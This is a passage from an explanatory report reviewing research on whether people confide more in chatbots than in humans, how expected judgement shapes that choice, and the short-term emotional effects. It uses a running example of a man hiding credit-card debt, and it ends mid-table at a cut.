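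According to TechTarget, the researchers showed nearly 2,000 people a few messages between a therapist and a hypothetical client with depression. They told some that the therapist was human and others that it was a chatbot. The participants were therefore judging someone else's conversation, with nothing of their own at stake.

Temple University's *Study questions whether chatbots are more judgmental their human counterparts* (2025) reports that the researchers also conducted 41 in-depth interviews to find out why the chatbot seemed judgemental. Interviewees thought that a chatbot could not understand someone deeply because it lacks human experience, and that it could not offer empathy or validate their feelings. To them, being judgemental meant what Raimi and colleagues call a "rush to judgment without fully grasping the issues".

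Participants in both sets of studies believed that a machine does not feel, but they drew different conclusions from this. Raveendhran and Foulk asked people whether they worried about the impression they had made, while Raimi and colleagues asked whether the listener was judgemental. Someone could say that a chatbot jumps to conclusions and that its opinion doesn't bother them, without contradicting themselves.

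The purpose of the conversation probably matters too. In Raveendhran and Foulk's studies, the listener was there to make people feel better. A screening service has to assess people, and they may want to be understood by whoever assesses them. The human alternative in screening was also better, since mental health professionals are trained to listen and the paid strangers in the live study were not. These differences could explain the conflicting results, but nobody can be sure until a single experiment varies both the purpose and the listener.

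If the purpose does matter, the man with the credit cards might feel differently about the same model in another setting. At midnight, he wanted comfort and a plan, and a listener without feelings suited him. But if his bank used the model to decide whether he qualified for lower repayments, and he had to explain to it why he had missed two payments, he might want someone who knew what it was like to be too frightened to open a letter.

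People can also judge too quickly, and some users turn to chatbots for that reason. One teenager interviewed by Ramirez and colleagues had never told a therapist about hurting herself and had lied about it on every mental health questionnaire. She expected professionals to assume she was suicidal, though she said self-harm does not always mean that.

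## Do people tell a chatbot more than they tell a person?

In most experiments, people disclose about as much to a chatbot as to a person, and sometimes less. Few of these experiments involved anything as shameful as a secret debt, and they did not all measure the same thing. People do admit more to a computer than to a human interviewer when the questions are embarrassing, and the evidence for this goes back to 1969.

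### What "more" can mean

Some researchers ask people about their disclosures, some analyse their words, and others ask only how willing they would be to disclose something. Very few check whether what people said was true.

The man with the credit cards could score differently on each measure. A week earlier, he might have said he would never discuss his finances with a machine. Afterwards, he might rate his message as extremely intimate because it was so hard to write. Software that counts emotional words would find none in "I owe £9,000 on two cards and have missed two payments."

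Truthfulness is the hardest to measure, because researchers rarely have an independent record of what people are hiding. When one way of asking produces more embarrassing admissions, they usually assume the extra ones are true. This assumption is reasonable for shoplifting, which few people falsely confess to, but less so for anything people might boast about.

### Questions on a screen

Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, combined 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared a computer form with a face-to-face interview or a paper form. On average, people disclosed about a third of a standard deviation more on the computer (d = 0.33). The results varied widely, and excluding six outlying studies reduced the average to 0.21.

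The size of the effect depended on the circumstances:

| What varied | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| What the computer replaced | Face-to-face interview: 0.62 | Paper form: 0.20 |
| Type of question | Sensitive: 0.35 | Not sensitive: 0.16 |
| Who was in the room | Respondent alone: 0.26 | Other people present: 0.15 |
| When the study came out | 1969–1982: 0.63 | 1983–1986: 0.28 |

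An effect of 0.62 means that if a computer user were randomly paired with someone questioned by an interviewer, the computer user would disclose more about two times out of three. Much of that advantage seems to come from removing the interviewer, since people disclosed only slightly more on a computer than on paper. The difference in disclosure between people who were alone and people who had company could be due to chance.

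The effect was also smaller in the early 1990s than in the earliest studies. People may at first have had what Weisband and Kiesler call "an illusion of privacy", then become less naive about computers. If so, the effect should have been smaller among students, who probably knew computers better than other adults, but it was not. The forms had also changed. Early ones often did not let people go back and correct an answer, so some of the extra disclosure may have been accidental, but few of the studies described their screens well enough to test this.

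All of these studies used forms, which have set questions and don't respond to the answers. Ticking "yes" beside a question about debt is easier than raising the subject yourself. But conversation may also encourage disclosure. In *Chatting about the unaccepted*, a two-week experiment with 193 people, participants more often admitted using news sources that others disapprove of when answering a chatbot than when filling in an ordinary web survey. No human asked the questions in either case, so the absence of a human listener can't explain the difference. How sociable, intimate or enjoyable the exchange felt didn't explain it either. Disclosure generally fell over the two weeks.

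### A virtual interviewer, with and without an operator

Interviewers can get more honest answers by having people write them on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope, so that the interviewer is still in the room but does not see the answers. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a virtual interviewer could also get more honest answers if people believed that nobody was watching.

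Participants spoke aloud to an animated figure on a screen. It asked where they came from, then about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finally about happier subjects such as what they were proud of. It nodded as they talked and could say "I'm sorry to hear that."

The experiment had a two-by-two design. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. Independently of what they told participants, they varied whether a person or software was really in control. Some people who thought they were alone with a machine therefore had a human operator, and some who thought a person was watching were talking to software.

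The same animated face asked every participant questions from the same library, whether they believed a person or a computer controlled it. Nobody else was in the room, and the operators were not supposed to know what participants had been told about them. Any difference in openness between the two groups should therefore come from the belief itself. If the researchers had compared software with a person, a difference could have come from the person asking better questions.

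People who believed they were talking to a computer had less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was in control (an average score of 16.54 compared with 18.61). They also did less impression management (56.29 compared with 59.76), although that result was only just statistically significant. Whether a person or a computer was really in control made no detectable difference to either measure, even though the automated version made more mistakes and people found it harder to use.

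Gratch and colleagues report a large effect on fear (d = 0.75), but their averages and standard errors imply an effect of about 0.4. Raveendhran and Foulk later found a similar effect when they changed only the label.

After the interview, the researchers measured impression management by asking people how much they agreed with flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions." Someone who agrees with many of these is probably trying to look good. The answers are harder to fake than answers to a direct question, but they don't show what people said during the interview. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of disclosure. Their experiment is good evidence that the belief made people less guarded, but only indirect evidence that they revealed more.

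The researchers recruited 239 people, but exclusions left 154, with 77 under each label. They removed 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, and everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer. Leaving out people who did not believe the story makes sense in an experiment about belief, but it also weakens the random assignment. If anxious people are quicker to believe that someone is watching them, more of them would remain in the "human" group, which would then look more fearful even if the label had no effect.

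The label also changed two things at once, because people in the "human" group could feel both judged and overheard. One of them said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there," which could be a complaint about either. A participant who believed the interviewer was automated mentioned judgment specifically: "A human being would be judgmental."

These were single interviews, and the effect may not last. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked repeatedly to a virtual human tried harder over time to look good, while people using a text-based system did so less. ChatGPT's users mostly type, so the text-based result may be more relevant to them.

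### Less fear, but no more disclosure

In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked people to talk either about something that worried them or about their schedule for the day. They told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. The partner was always a person, because chatbots at the time could not reply well enough. *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, an account by one of the researchers in Public Health Post, reports that people disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to the human.

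Whether people think the partner is a chatbot may matter more when the partner's replies vary. In Ho's (2018) dissertation, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, partners gave either validating or invalidating replies. People's immediate reactions depended only on which kind of reply they received, but what they disclosed also depended on whether they thought the partner was a chatbot.

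*Digital Confessions* (2024) compared conversations with a human and with a chatbot in an experiment with 286 people, and also varied how empathetic the partner was. People were less afraid of being judged by the chatbot, but they trusted the human more. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate in both cases.

Only perceived anonymity was directly related to how intimate people said their disclosures were, so the results don't clearly show that lower fear and lower trust cancelled each other out. If anonymity is what matters, the man might have told a debt helpline just as much, as long as he didn't have to give his name.

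People may also use different standards when they rate their own disclosures. Someone might rate a story about a divorce as very intimate when told to a stranger, but rate the same words as less intimate when typed to a chatbot. Equal ratings could therefore hide different disclosures. Analyzing the text avoids this problem, and Raveendhran and Foulk's counts of negative words showed no reliable difference either.

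Combining many studies would show whether these results are typical. *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025), a conference paper, combines 21 quantitative studies, but its abstract reports neither an average effect nor whether people disclosed more to machines or to humans.

### Telling people that the chatbot is human

In one small experiment, people said more to a chatbot when they were told it was human. If fear of human judgement made people hold back, they should have said less. *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes how 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant.

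People wrote longer answers to Sam than to D12, felt they had disclosed more, and found the conversation more comforting. But their answers to D12 expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative. Whether people disclosed more to Sam or to D12 could therefore depend on whether disclosure is measured by word count or by emotion.

Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that most participants suspected that Sam, who was introduced as human, was also a chatbot. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, concludes that the name and introduction were enough to change how people behaved. People may also have written more to Sam out of politeness, in case Sam was real. The questions were about work, health, social life and personal goals, which gave people little reason to fear judgement. The study had only 22 participants, so the result needs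 replication.

Laban told Dolan that people in his previous research had disclosed more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) describes three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which people answered aloud questions from a human, a humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that controlled comparisons of these kinds of listener found no significant difference in the topics people chose. But the questions in those experiments largely set the topics, such as student finances or family relationships, so people had limited scope to choose different ones.

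What people tell a machine at a first meeting may also be a poor guide to what they will tell it later. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks and told it more as time passed. Disclosure fell over two weeks in the news experiment, but reporting which websites you visited is very different from talking about your life, and people may have got bored with it.

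A much larger study found a smaller effect of the label. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two overlapping experiments with 492 students in total. The students took part in an online version of the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering personal questions, including one about their most treasured memory.

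In the second experiment, 334 students answered these questions after being told that their partner was a human or an AI. Both groups read replies from the same set. Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote less, about 182 words in total compared with 198.

Kleinert and colleagues measured self-disclosure with software that calculates what share of the words refer to the self, emotions or social life. The average scores were almost identical, at 34.14 with the AI label and 34.05 with the human one. Because the score is a share, a shorter answer can score just as high. Multiplying the average share by the average answer length gives roughly 62 such words written to the supposed AI and 68 to the supposed human. The AI label therefore seems to have made the students write less without changing the kind of thing they wrote.

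This measure cannot show whether someone has revealed a secret. It would give "My friends and I love happy songs" a very high score but give zero to "The cards are at £9,000", which admits a debt. The researchers also excluded people with mental health difficulties, who might have had more to confide and more reason to fear being judged.

### A chatbot that talks about itself

People tend to match each other's openness, so a listener who reveals something personal can draw out more in return. Kleinert and colleagues tested this in their first experiment, in which all participants believed they were talking to another student. Some read replies that real students had written in advance, while others read replies from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which the researchers had told to invent six students and answer as them.

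The invented students disclosed more than the real ones, with average scores of 38.03 and 32.31 on the personal questions. Participants who read the AI's replies also scored a little higher themselves, at 34.80 compared with 33.26, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The partner's score explained only about 3% of the variation in how much participants disclosed.

Everyone in this experiment thought a human was reading, so they had no reason to feel safe from human judgement. Any extra openness must have come from the replies. Replies could have the same effect on people who know they are using a chatbot. They might disclose more to it than to a reserved human, even if they fear judgement just as much.

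But the replies were fiction, because the model had no treasured memories. An ordinary chatbot would usually say it has none if asked. Companion apps are more likely to produce such replies, because their characters often have life stories. The replies in the experiment were also fixed in advance, so neither the real nor the invented students could react to what a participant wrote, and both lacked much of what makes a good confidant.

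Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can improve how people rate it by disclosing even a little about itself. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people felt more intimacy with a chatbot that disclosed something about itself than with one that disclosed nothing, but deep disclosures produced no more intimacy than slight ones. Trust did not differ significantly. *You Go First* (2023), an experiment with 86 people in which a hidden human operated the chatbot, did find that people trusted the chatbot more when it shared things about itself. These are ratings of the chatbot, so they don't show that people told it more. Schlögl (2023), in *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?*, summarises an experiment that did examine what people disclosed, and in which they disclosed more broadly and deeply to a chatbot with a human appearance.

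### When the human is a doctor

The experiment least favourable to chatbots comes from *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026). Its 373 participants were asked to imagine a mental health consultation in which they had already said they felt disconnected from friends and family. The last question was "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Participants then rated how willing they would be to disclose private information.

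They were most willing in person, with an average of 4.78, compared with 4.23 for a doctor chatting with them by computer and 3.85 for a chatbot called MindGuideBot. The researchers had expected chatbots to make people less inhibited, citing earlier experiments in which people who thought they were talking to a computer showed stronger emotions and raters judged them more willing to disclose. But participants in this experiment did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot than with either doctor.

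There was a clear difference between the chatbot and a doctor in the same room, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen was small enough to be due to chance. The on-screen comparison may also have failed because many people in that doctor group apparently did not believe they were chatting with a human, even though the screen showed the doctor's name and a human icon. Asked whether they had been chatting with a machine, they agreed nearly as strongly as people in the chatbot group (5.12 and 5.92 on a scale from 1 to 7).

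Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people withhold information from medical chatbots because they doubt that a machine is accountable or will keep their data safe. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure trust. Telling a doctor may also have a clearer benefit, because a doctor can provide the diagnosis and treatment that someone who hears voices may need. Doctors are also trained to hear such things calmly.

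Participants in this experiment only imagined a consultation, so none of them disclosed anything. They could picture an ideal doctor with plenty of time, and they didn't have to watch the doctor's face as they answered. Real patients may be much less forthcoming than they expect to be.

Asking people how comfortable they are can also overstate how much they prefer a machine. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents were at least as comfortable discussing subjects such as crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human. However, most had no preference. Nobody in the first round was more comfortable with the AI, and only six people in the second round were.

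### The missing comparison

Shame probably explains much of why these results differ. In the studies of computer forms, the effect was about twice as large for sensitive questions as for others. Most of the chatbot experiments asked about daily life, and people describing their career goals, for example, have little to gain from a listener who doesn't judge. The medical experiment did ask about something stigmatised, but participants only imagined the situation, and the alternative to the chatbot was a doctor.

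People who use these systems in daily life say they disclose more to them than to other people. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI systems for improving health habits, included a diary. Participants said they had told the diary more than they would normally be comfortable telling other people, including about the death of a relative. One wrote about things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about". These are participants' own estimates of what they would have told someone else, and nobody checked what they did tell their friends.

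The experiments and the users' accounts may both be right, because the alternative to the chatbot is different in each. In an experiment, everyone has to talk to either a person or a chatbot, and the researchers compare what participants disclose to each. At one in the morning, the man's alternative to the chatbot was to tell nobody. If an experiment had required him to describe his debt to a stranger, he might have disclosed as much as he did to the chatbot, but in real life he would not have approached a stranger.

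An experiment that gives everyone a partner can't detect people who would otherwise have stayed silent. Respondents to the Elon University survey who had told AI things they would keep from others may include many such people, but a survey can't establish that they would have stayed silent without chatbots. Some might have written in a diary or posted anonymously, and a few might eventually have told a friend.

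### Short answers and unnecessary details

Feeling less social pressure does not always make people say more. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) studied interviews led by an AI model and found that some participants were more willing to share because no human was listening. Others gave shallower answers for the same reason, since they felt no obligation to elaborate. A person who looks puzzled or waits in silence often gets a fuller explanation. Someone might therefore admit a debt to a chatbot sooner than to a person but explain less about how it happened.

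People may give a machine more information for reasons other than feeling less judged. Erasmus School of Economics' *Study finds AI matches humans in conducting job interviews* describes an experiment with 70,000 job applicants, in which interviews by an AI voice agent contained more information relevant to hiring than interviews by human recruiters. The AI may have covered the questions more consistently. Applicants want to look good whoever is asking, so they are unlikely to have been less guarded with the AI.

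People tell chatbots some things that serve no purpose. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about a sensitive topic, and the researchers then let some of them revise the transcript. Those who edited with an AI tool disclosed less identifying information, and their answers remained just as useful for research, so some of the details they had given were evidently unnecessary. The study had no human interviewer for comparison, so it doesn't show that people would have told a person less. The man could easily give unnecessary details too, such as the names of his partner and her employer, which a chatbot doesn't need to work out a repayment plan.

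## How does expecting judgement shape the choice between a chatbot and a person?

People are more likely to choose a chatbot over a person if they expect the person to judge them more. This fear may often be exaggerated, because people who talk to a stranger feel much less judged than they had expected.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to choose a listener, because experiments that assign one can't show whom people would have approached on their own. For the first three of their four studies, they recruited 1,951 adults online. Each participant wrote a few sentences about an emotional experience from the past month, good or bad, and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI or with another participant, a stranger.

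### What people expect from each

Most participants chose the AI (75.5% in the first study, 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third). They also rated 14 statements about what talking to each listener would be like, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows which listener they expected to be better, and by how many points on average.

| Expected to be | Everyone | Those who chose AI | Those who chose a human |
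|---|---|---|---|
| More supportive | Human by 0.79 | Human by 0.10 | Human by 2.24 |
| Less judgemental | AI by 1.32 | AI by 1.93 | No clear difference |
| Better at keeping a confidence | AI by 0.39 | AI by 1.04 | Human by 0.97 |
| Better at giving advice | No clear difference | AI by 0.63 | Human by 1.26 |

On average, participants expected a stranger to be more supportive than AI (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71). These expectations differed greatly between those who chose AI and those who chose a human. Those who chose AI expected almost as much support from it as from a stranger, and far less judgement. The one-third of participants who chose a human expected no more judgement from a stranger than from AI, so they had little reason to avoid people for fear of being judged.

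Shi and colleagues then calculated how well each expectation predicted the choice. Expected judgement was a strong predictor, but expected support was a somewhat stronger one. For someone equally likely to choose either listener, a one-standard-deviation improvement in their view of human support, relative to AI support, would multiply their odds of choosing the human by 3.25, giving a probability of about 76%. The same improvement in how non-judgemental they expected the human to be would multiply the odds by 2.25, giving a probability of about 69%. Advice and confidentiality were weaker predictors, with odds ratios of 1.40 and 1.36.

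People might also adjust their opinions to fit a choice they have already made. To check this, the researchers asked for the choice first in one study and the ratings first in the other two, and found the same pattern in each. But they didn't change anyone's expectations, so they can't show that expecting judgement caused the choice. People who often confide in AI may both think well of it and choose it out of habit, and participants' choices did closely match whom they usually confided in.

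### When the problem is embarrassing

Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management and two colleagues at the University of Chicago came closer to testing cause and effect, because they varied how embarrassing a problem was. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three of their experiments. In one, 965 people imagined having a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some read that the problem came from unavoidable medical bills, and others from frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human adviser unless its cause was embarrassing.

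People generally thought the human adviser was more competent, so choosing AI meant giving up some expertise to avoid being judged. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports the researchers' explanation that clients may not mention something embarrassing because the expert could think less of them as people. Clients who leave out such details benefit less from the adviser's expertise.

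Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the subject was and how highly independent experts rated each adviser. People chose AI when the subject was embarrassing enough, such as being caught exaggerating their qualifications. They also chose it when the experts rated it highly enough, even if there was little to be embarrassed about. Fear of judgement can therefore lead people to choose AI, but their choice alone doesn't prove that they were afraid.

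Both of these experiments used imagined problems. In the third, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own to a human or an AI adviser, and earned more money for disclosing more. Two independent reviewers found that people justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to AI.

This is more direct evidence of reduced impression management than Gratch and colleagues' questionnaire provided. But people who make fewer excuses don't necessarily disclose more. The man with the credit cards could admit to a human adviser that he gambled, blaming pressure at work, and tell a chatbot only that he owes £9,000.

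### When most people choose a human

In other experiments, most people preferred a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving to tell their father how much they care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. For each one, they picked from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI" and received a sympathetic message actually written by that source.

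Across the four studies, people chose the human over the AI between 57% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's messages as more empathetic and said those messages made them feel more heard. The AI's advantage in these ratings was large when the human messages came from student research assistants, but much smaller when they came from trained crisis responders and other people who had written especially good ones.

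Shi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their participants expected a conversation, while Wenger's expected a single message. Someone who has to keep talking may worry more about what the listener thinks. Bereaved people also have little to be condemned for, so they have less reason to avoid a human listener. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Wenger and colleagues' last study, 148 people wrote about their own work, relationships and personal struggles and still chose a human 58% of the time.

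Repeating the choice may also have brought the average closer to half, because a person who has to choose twenty times may try both decks out of curiosity. Although humans were the majority choice in the first study, a quarter of participants picked AI most of the time.

### Getting a partner they did not want

Everyone in Wenger and colleagues' studies received a message from the source they had chosen. This makes the higher ratings for AI hard to interpret, because people may have picked AI only for situations where they expected it to do well.

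Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their second and third studies by assigning partners at random, whatever people had chosen. This produced four groups, because people who wanted AI and people who wanted a stranger could each get either one. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Participants typed with their partner for five minutes about the experience they had recalled. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and it was given the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

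After excluding failed conversations, the researchers compared 944 people. Those who wanted AI and got it were the most positive, ahead of those who wanted a stranger and got one. On a seven-point scale, they were 1.22 points more satisfied than people who wanted AI but got a stranger, and they rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher.

People who had wanted to talk to a stranger but got an AI rated its empathy no higher than people who talked to a stranger rated the stranger's. They enjoyed the conversation about as much and were no more eager to continue it, but they were about half a point more satisfied. The AI's advantage over humans therefore came mainly from people who had wanted to talk to an AI. Among people who talked to a stranger, whether they had wanted to made no clear difference.

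The replies themselves don't seem to explain this. When a language model rated the AI's messages for empathy, the scores were about the same whether or not the person had chosen AI, so people apparently responded differently to equally sympathetic words.

The study doesn't show that having a choice improves the experience, though the paper's title might suggest this. Partners were assigned at random, but participants already had their own preferences. People who choose AI probably like talking to it more anyway, and they might have enjoyed the conversation just as much if nobody had asked them to choose.

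The human listeners were also a fairly weak comparison for the AI, writing about 15 words per message while the AI wrote about 57. Participants wrote more to the AI too, about 29 words per message compared with 21 to a stranger. The AI's longer messages may have prompted these longer answers, since Kleinert and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction when both groups read replies from the same set.

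### A fear that five minutes can reduce

Before the conversations, participants expected a stranger to score 1.32 points worse than AI on the non-judgement scale. After one short conversation with a stranger, they rated that person 1.23 points better than they had expected, a difference almost as large as the expected gap between a stranger and AI.

This suggests that much of the fear was mistaken. People may have chosen AI partly to avoid a reaction that most strangers would not have had.

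But the two figures aren't directly comparable. The expected gap comes from all 1,894 people in the analysis, including those in the first study, who never talked to anyone. The improvement comes from the 415 who talked to a stranger. Ratings of AI also rose, by 0.52 points, among people who talked to it. If these changes applied to everyone, the gap would shrink from 1.32 points to about 0.6. People would still find AI less judgemental, but the difference would be less than half what they had expected.

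It may also have been reasonable for participants to expect judgement from an ordinary stranger. They first rated a stranger in general, then rated a particular listener who had been instructed to be kind and had just been nice to them.

The researchers also excluded conversations in which a partner dropped out, something went wrong technically or either side sent fewer than three messages, so some of the worst conversations are missing. This removed about 23% of the people in the human condition, listeners included, and 11% of those in the AI condition. A listener who stops replying halfway through a painful story could easily seem judgemental. Shi and colleagues report that the results were not substantially different when they included everyone who had a conversation with their assigned partner, but they couldn't include conversations that never took place.

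The scale also measures more than its name suggests. Two of its four statements were about sharing "in a non-judgmental setting" and worrying over the impression one makes, but the other two were about being true to oneself and being open about one's emotions. Someone could therefore score higher because typing to a stranger was easier than expected, without having changed their mind about how strangers judge.

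Shi and colleagues asked people how judged they felt, but did not ask the listeners what they thought. *Let It Go*, by Kardas, Kumar and Epley, reports twelve experiments comparing how people expect others to react to unflattering information about them with how others do react. Some participants imagined a situation, such as that of a person who runs up serious credit card debt and stops paying bills without telling their family. Others revealed real secrets to people they knew. Those revealing the information consistently expected harsher judgement than the recipients gave or thought they would give.

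Kardas and colleagues explain this as a difference in attention. A person about to confess thinks mostly about what they did wrong. The listener hears about that too, but also notices the person's trust and honesty. People made more accurate predictions when the researchers directed their attention to positive thoughts.

McCombs School of Business' *The (Wrong) Reason We Keep Secrets* describes an experiment in which participants had lied. Of those told that they would probably not be judged harshly, 92% chose to admit the lie, a larger share than among those who were not told this.

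These are averages, and some listeners do react badly. People who agree to reveal a secret for an experiment probably choose one they expect the relationship to survive. The man's partner might forgive the debt but not the lie about his bonus, and he can't predict her reaction from an experiment. He has twice stopped before finding out, and if he tells only a chatbot about the debt, he will avoid her judgement but won't learn whether he was right to fear it.

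### How one conversation affects the next choice

After the five-minute conversations, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather talk to a human stranger or an AI companion the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had just talked to AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

Those figures correspond to odds of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of AI in the first group and about 0.8 to 1 in the second, so the odds of choosing AI were about 2.8 times as high after a conversation with AI. People sticking with their first choice does not fully explain this difference, because those who had originally wanted a human were more likely to want AI next time if they got AI, and those who had originally wanted AI were more likely to want a human next time if they got a human.

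The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that one experience with a source of support tends to make people more likely to choose the same source next time. It can lead towards people as well as machines, and in this experiment most of the movement seems to have been towards people.

Talking to a stranger changed the share of people who wanted AI much more than talking to AI did. In the group that talked to a stranger, the share fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, or by about 17 points. In the group that talked to AI, it rose from 67.7% to 70.1%, or by about 2 points.

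The comparison is approximate, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second offered a "human stranger", which sounds less inviting. The experiment also lacked a control group that had no conversation, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds without one. People may have been influenced by what they had just done, or they may have wanted to try the other option.

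Lower fear of judgement could explain why participants shifted towards choosing a person. Those who talked to a stranger found strangers much less judgemental than they had expected, but not more supportive. Those among them who had wanted a human rated the support 0.69 points lower than they had predicted. The researchers didn't test whether lower fear of judgement caused the shift, and other beliefs they measured may also have changed.

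### Starting with a task

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) argues that path dependence is stronger with AI than with people. A friend may be asleep or distracted, while a chatbot is always available and answers at once. Each good experience makes the chatbot seem a safer choice and makes going back to people, who are less predictable, seem harder.

If anything, the five-minute conversations suggest that a person has a stronger effect than AI. But the argument depends more on how many conversations people have with each than on the effect of any one conversation. Shi and colleagues' experiment gave hundreds of people a patient stranger to talk to, at least half of whom would have preferred a machine, but nobody provides one for the man with the credit cards at midnight. If he can reach only the chatbot, he will keep having experiences that favour it and few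 that might correct his fear of people.

He may not have set out to confide. Shi and colleagues argue that people often "stumble into" emotional support while using a general-purpose chatbot for something else. A worker who wants help with a tense email may start complaining about the colleague it is for, and find the reply comforting. The researchers compare this to a work friendship that begins with a shared task and later becomes personal. For the man, a request for a repayment plan could turn into a conversation about shame.

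Some of the evidence comes from an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. Its members have become unusually attached to AI, so their histories may not be typical. A routine request could plausibly lead to a lasting change in whom other users confide in too, but the analysis can't show how often this happens.

### A month of daily conversations

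The fourth study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* followed people for 28 days instead of five minutes. It used data from a trial run with OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a paper on loneliness and emotional dependence. The 981 participants talked to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day and 5.3 minutes on average.

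The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three kinds of conversation. Some discussed a set personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others discussed a set impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference.

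Over the month, the share who picked a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who picked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The changes depended heavily on what people had talked about:

| Daily conversations | Chose a chatbot, before | Chose a chatbot, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
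| Impersonal topics | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed impersonal subjects with ChatGPT for a month hardly changed. Compared with them, the personal-topic and any-topic groups both became clearly more willing to choose a chatbot, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone doesn't seem to explain the shift. Only the personal-topic group became clearly less willing to choose a human. The any-topic group showed a smaller fall that could be due to chance.

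This study also addresses a weakness of the earlier ones, in which the only human available was a stranger. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, many more people chose a human than a chatbot, probably because "human" could mean a friend, a partner or a therapist.

Shi and colleagues also used automated classifiers to count 13 behaviours in the conversations, such as the user sharing a problem or the AI expressing affection. Twelve predicted a preference for AI at the end, after adjusting for people's original preferences. The strongest predictor was the AI validating the user's feelings. People who received one standard deviation more validation than average had about twice the odds of choosing a chatbot (odds ratio 1.98). However, the researchers did not vary how much validation people received. Someone who was already warming to the chatbot may have told it more about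 their feelings, giving it more to validate.

The groups also differed before the month began. Among people assigned to personal topics, 31.6% already chose a chatbot, compared with 20.2% of those assigned to impersonal ones. Random assignment should make groups similar, and with roughly 330 people in each, chance would rarely produce an 11-percentage-point gap.

Dropout may be the reason. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after removing those who missed surveys or daily tasks, hardly used the chatbot or withdrew. People who disliked telling a machine about their lives may have been especially likely to leave the personal-topic group, so those who stayed would have been more open to it from the start. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the figures. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference for AI, which helps, but it can't show how the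 people who left would have changed, and they might have come to like the chatbot less.

The trial also measured what people said they would prefer, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge may not match what they do. Someone who ticks "chatbot" on a survey might still confide in her sister that evening because her sister happens to call. The man with the credit cards might tick "human, in-person" and mean it, then open ChatGPT again at midnight because he is afraid to tell his partner.

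## Does confiding in a chatbot make people feel better?

Talking to a chatbot usually makes people feel a little better for a short time. Results over several weeks are mixed. A chatbot designed for therapy has relieved depression, but in one of the largest experiments so far, people who had personal conversations with AI every day became lonelier. There is little evidence about longer periods.

### The first fifteen minutes

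Much of the research measures loneliness, the gap between the social connection people have and the connection they want. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people how lonely they felt before and after 15 minutes of a single activity. Some chatted with "Jessie", a friendly companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The table shows average loneliness on a 100-point scale.

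| Activity | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Jessie, known to be AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
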